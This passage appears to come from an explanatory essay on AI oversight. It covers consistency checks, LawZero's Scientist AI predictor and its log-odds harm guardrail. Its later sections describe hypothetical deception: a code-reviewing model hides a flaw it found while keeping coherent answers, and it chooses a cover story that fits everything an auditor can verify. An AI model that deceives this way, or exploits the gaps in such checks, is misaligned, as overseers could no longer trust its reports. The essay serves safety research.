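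"Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks" tested chess programs, forecasts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and language models' legal predictions about human rights violations and bail, and found clear inconsistencies in all three areas. Failures were rare on typical inputs, especially in chess, but an adversarial search found significantly more. Passing a random sample of checks is therefore weak evidence that a model will be consistent on inputs chosen to exploit it.

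Later researchers turned the idea into the arbitrage scores described earlier. Paleka and colleagues also released 3,000 checks on forecasts that resolve in 2028, so researchers can score the forecasts years before they know the outcomes. The link that Potash found between inconsistency and error within a single model is especially useful for oversight because it helps reviewers decide which answers to examine.

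### Scientist AI

LawZero, a Montréal nonprofit, wants to make consistency part of training. Its proposed Scientist AI would "make honest predictions about the world without pursuing goals of its own" (LawZero, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda*, 2026). The original proposal, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), describes the ideal answer to a question as an average of all possible theories' predictions, with each theory weighted by its probability given the data. Nobody can list every theory, so a neural network would learn to approximate the average.

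*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the safety case for a predictor that would learn from a fixed dataset. The dataset records most text as claims by a particular source, so the predictor must estimate whether each claim is true. The training objective is minimized only when the predictor's answers equal the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from its starting assumptions and the data. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, so the predictor should have no incentive to steer events.

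The predictor can answer a question directly, which is fast, but Bengio and colleagues describe this kind of computation as "potentially incoherent". It can also use a second component, the Explainer, which generates statements relevant to the question, such as a proof sketch for a mathematical conjecture. The predictor estimates how likely each statement is and how likely the answer is if the statement is true, and the system averages the results using the law of total probability. The average is reliable only if the predictor's separate probabilities are consistent with one another.

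The safety case also relies on comparing probabilities. A guardrail compares the log-odds of a specified harm if the system releases an answer with the log-odds if it withholds the answer, and blocks the answer if releasing it raises the log-odds by a set limit or more. Suppose the limit is 0.25 and releasing an answer would raise the chance of harm from 2% to 3%. The log-odds would rise by 0.42, so the guardrail would block the answer. If an inconsistency between the two estimates hid 0.20 of that increase, the guardrail would measure a rise of only 0.22 and let the answer through. Potash found average gaps of about 0.20 in several current models, although an error that affected both harm estimates equally would cancel out.

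Small risks can also accumulate. If ten answers each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.20, and the increases added up, the chance of harm would rise from 2% to about 13% without any single answer reaching the limit. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a real system would need a way to relate the effects of single answers to the total. They also assume that withholding an answer is safe, and say that situations where withholding is unsafe need separate analysis.

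Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor. The limit is the largest share of dangerous predictors among untrained ones with similar training loss, multiplied by the factor by which training can increase that share. They argue that this limit is small because serious harm would require many coordinated errors. In their example, a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot would have to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, the share making all 10,000 would be only 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

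The theorem doesn't assume that errors are independent, but the example shows how much the argument depends on errors not sharing a direction. Current models' errors often share one. Qwen's first-token readout gave too little probability to a whole class of statements, and a similar bias against "this will cause harm" could produce thousands of errors in the same direction without any plan behind them. Bengio and colleagues recognize that their estimate can collapse if harmful errors lie along common directions. Their training objective would penalize such a bias, but the paper sets requirements for a future system and doesn't test one.

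### Consistent answers can be false

A coherence check cannot detect a model that is consistently wrong, such as one that gives a dangerous case a probability of 0.05 for "unsafe" and 0.95 for "safe". Even when the direct and indirect answers in Potash's test agreed to within 0.1, the direct answers missed the correct log-odds by an average of 0.21 to 0.41, depending on the model. For probabilities near 50%, this error is about 5 to 10 percentage points. Some of it comes from items that described the odds only in words.

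A deceptive model can also pass a coherence test. Suppose a model reviewing code has found a hidden flaw but answers every question as if it had learned that the code was harmless. Probabilities conditional on a false statement still obey the probability axioms, provided the statement had a probability above zero to begin with. The model's answers would therefore be coherent, and checking them for Dutch books would not reveal the lie.

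To stay coherent, a model that lies must keep its other claims consistent with the lie. If it says that a manager approved a payment, it should also expect a record of the approval, which an auditor can look for. Coherence checks are therefore more useful when they connect a model's claims to facts that someone can verify independently. But a model that deceives carefully would choose a story that fits everything the auditor can check, such as that the manager approved the payment by phone.

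Training a model to pass the checks would also make the checks weaker evidence, because a model can learn to be coherent without being accurate, as some of Dragonevskiy's models did. Overseers should keep some kinds of check out of training.

Bengio and colleagues expect their design to make deception harder. The predictor's explanations would contribute to its answers, so an explanation that did not support its conclusion would create an inconsistency that training would penalize. But they accept that this only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, that is, getting a model to report what it knows. Knowledge that the predictor cannot express in words might never appear in its explanations. Even a predictor that matched the Bayesian posterior exactly could miss a danger that its data did not reveal.
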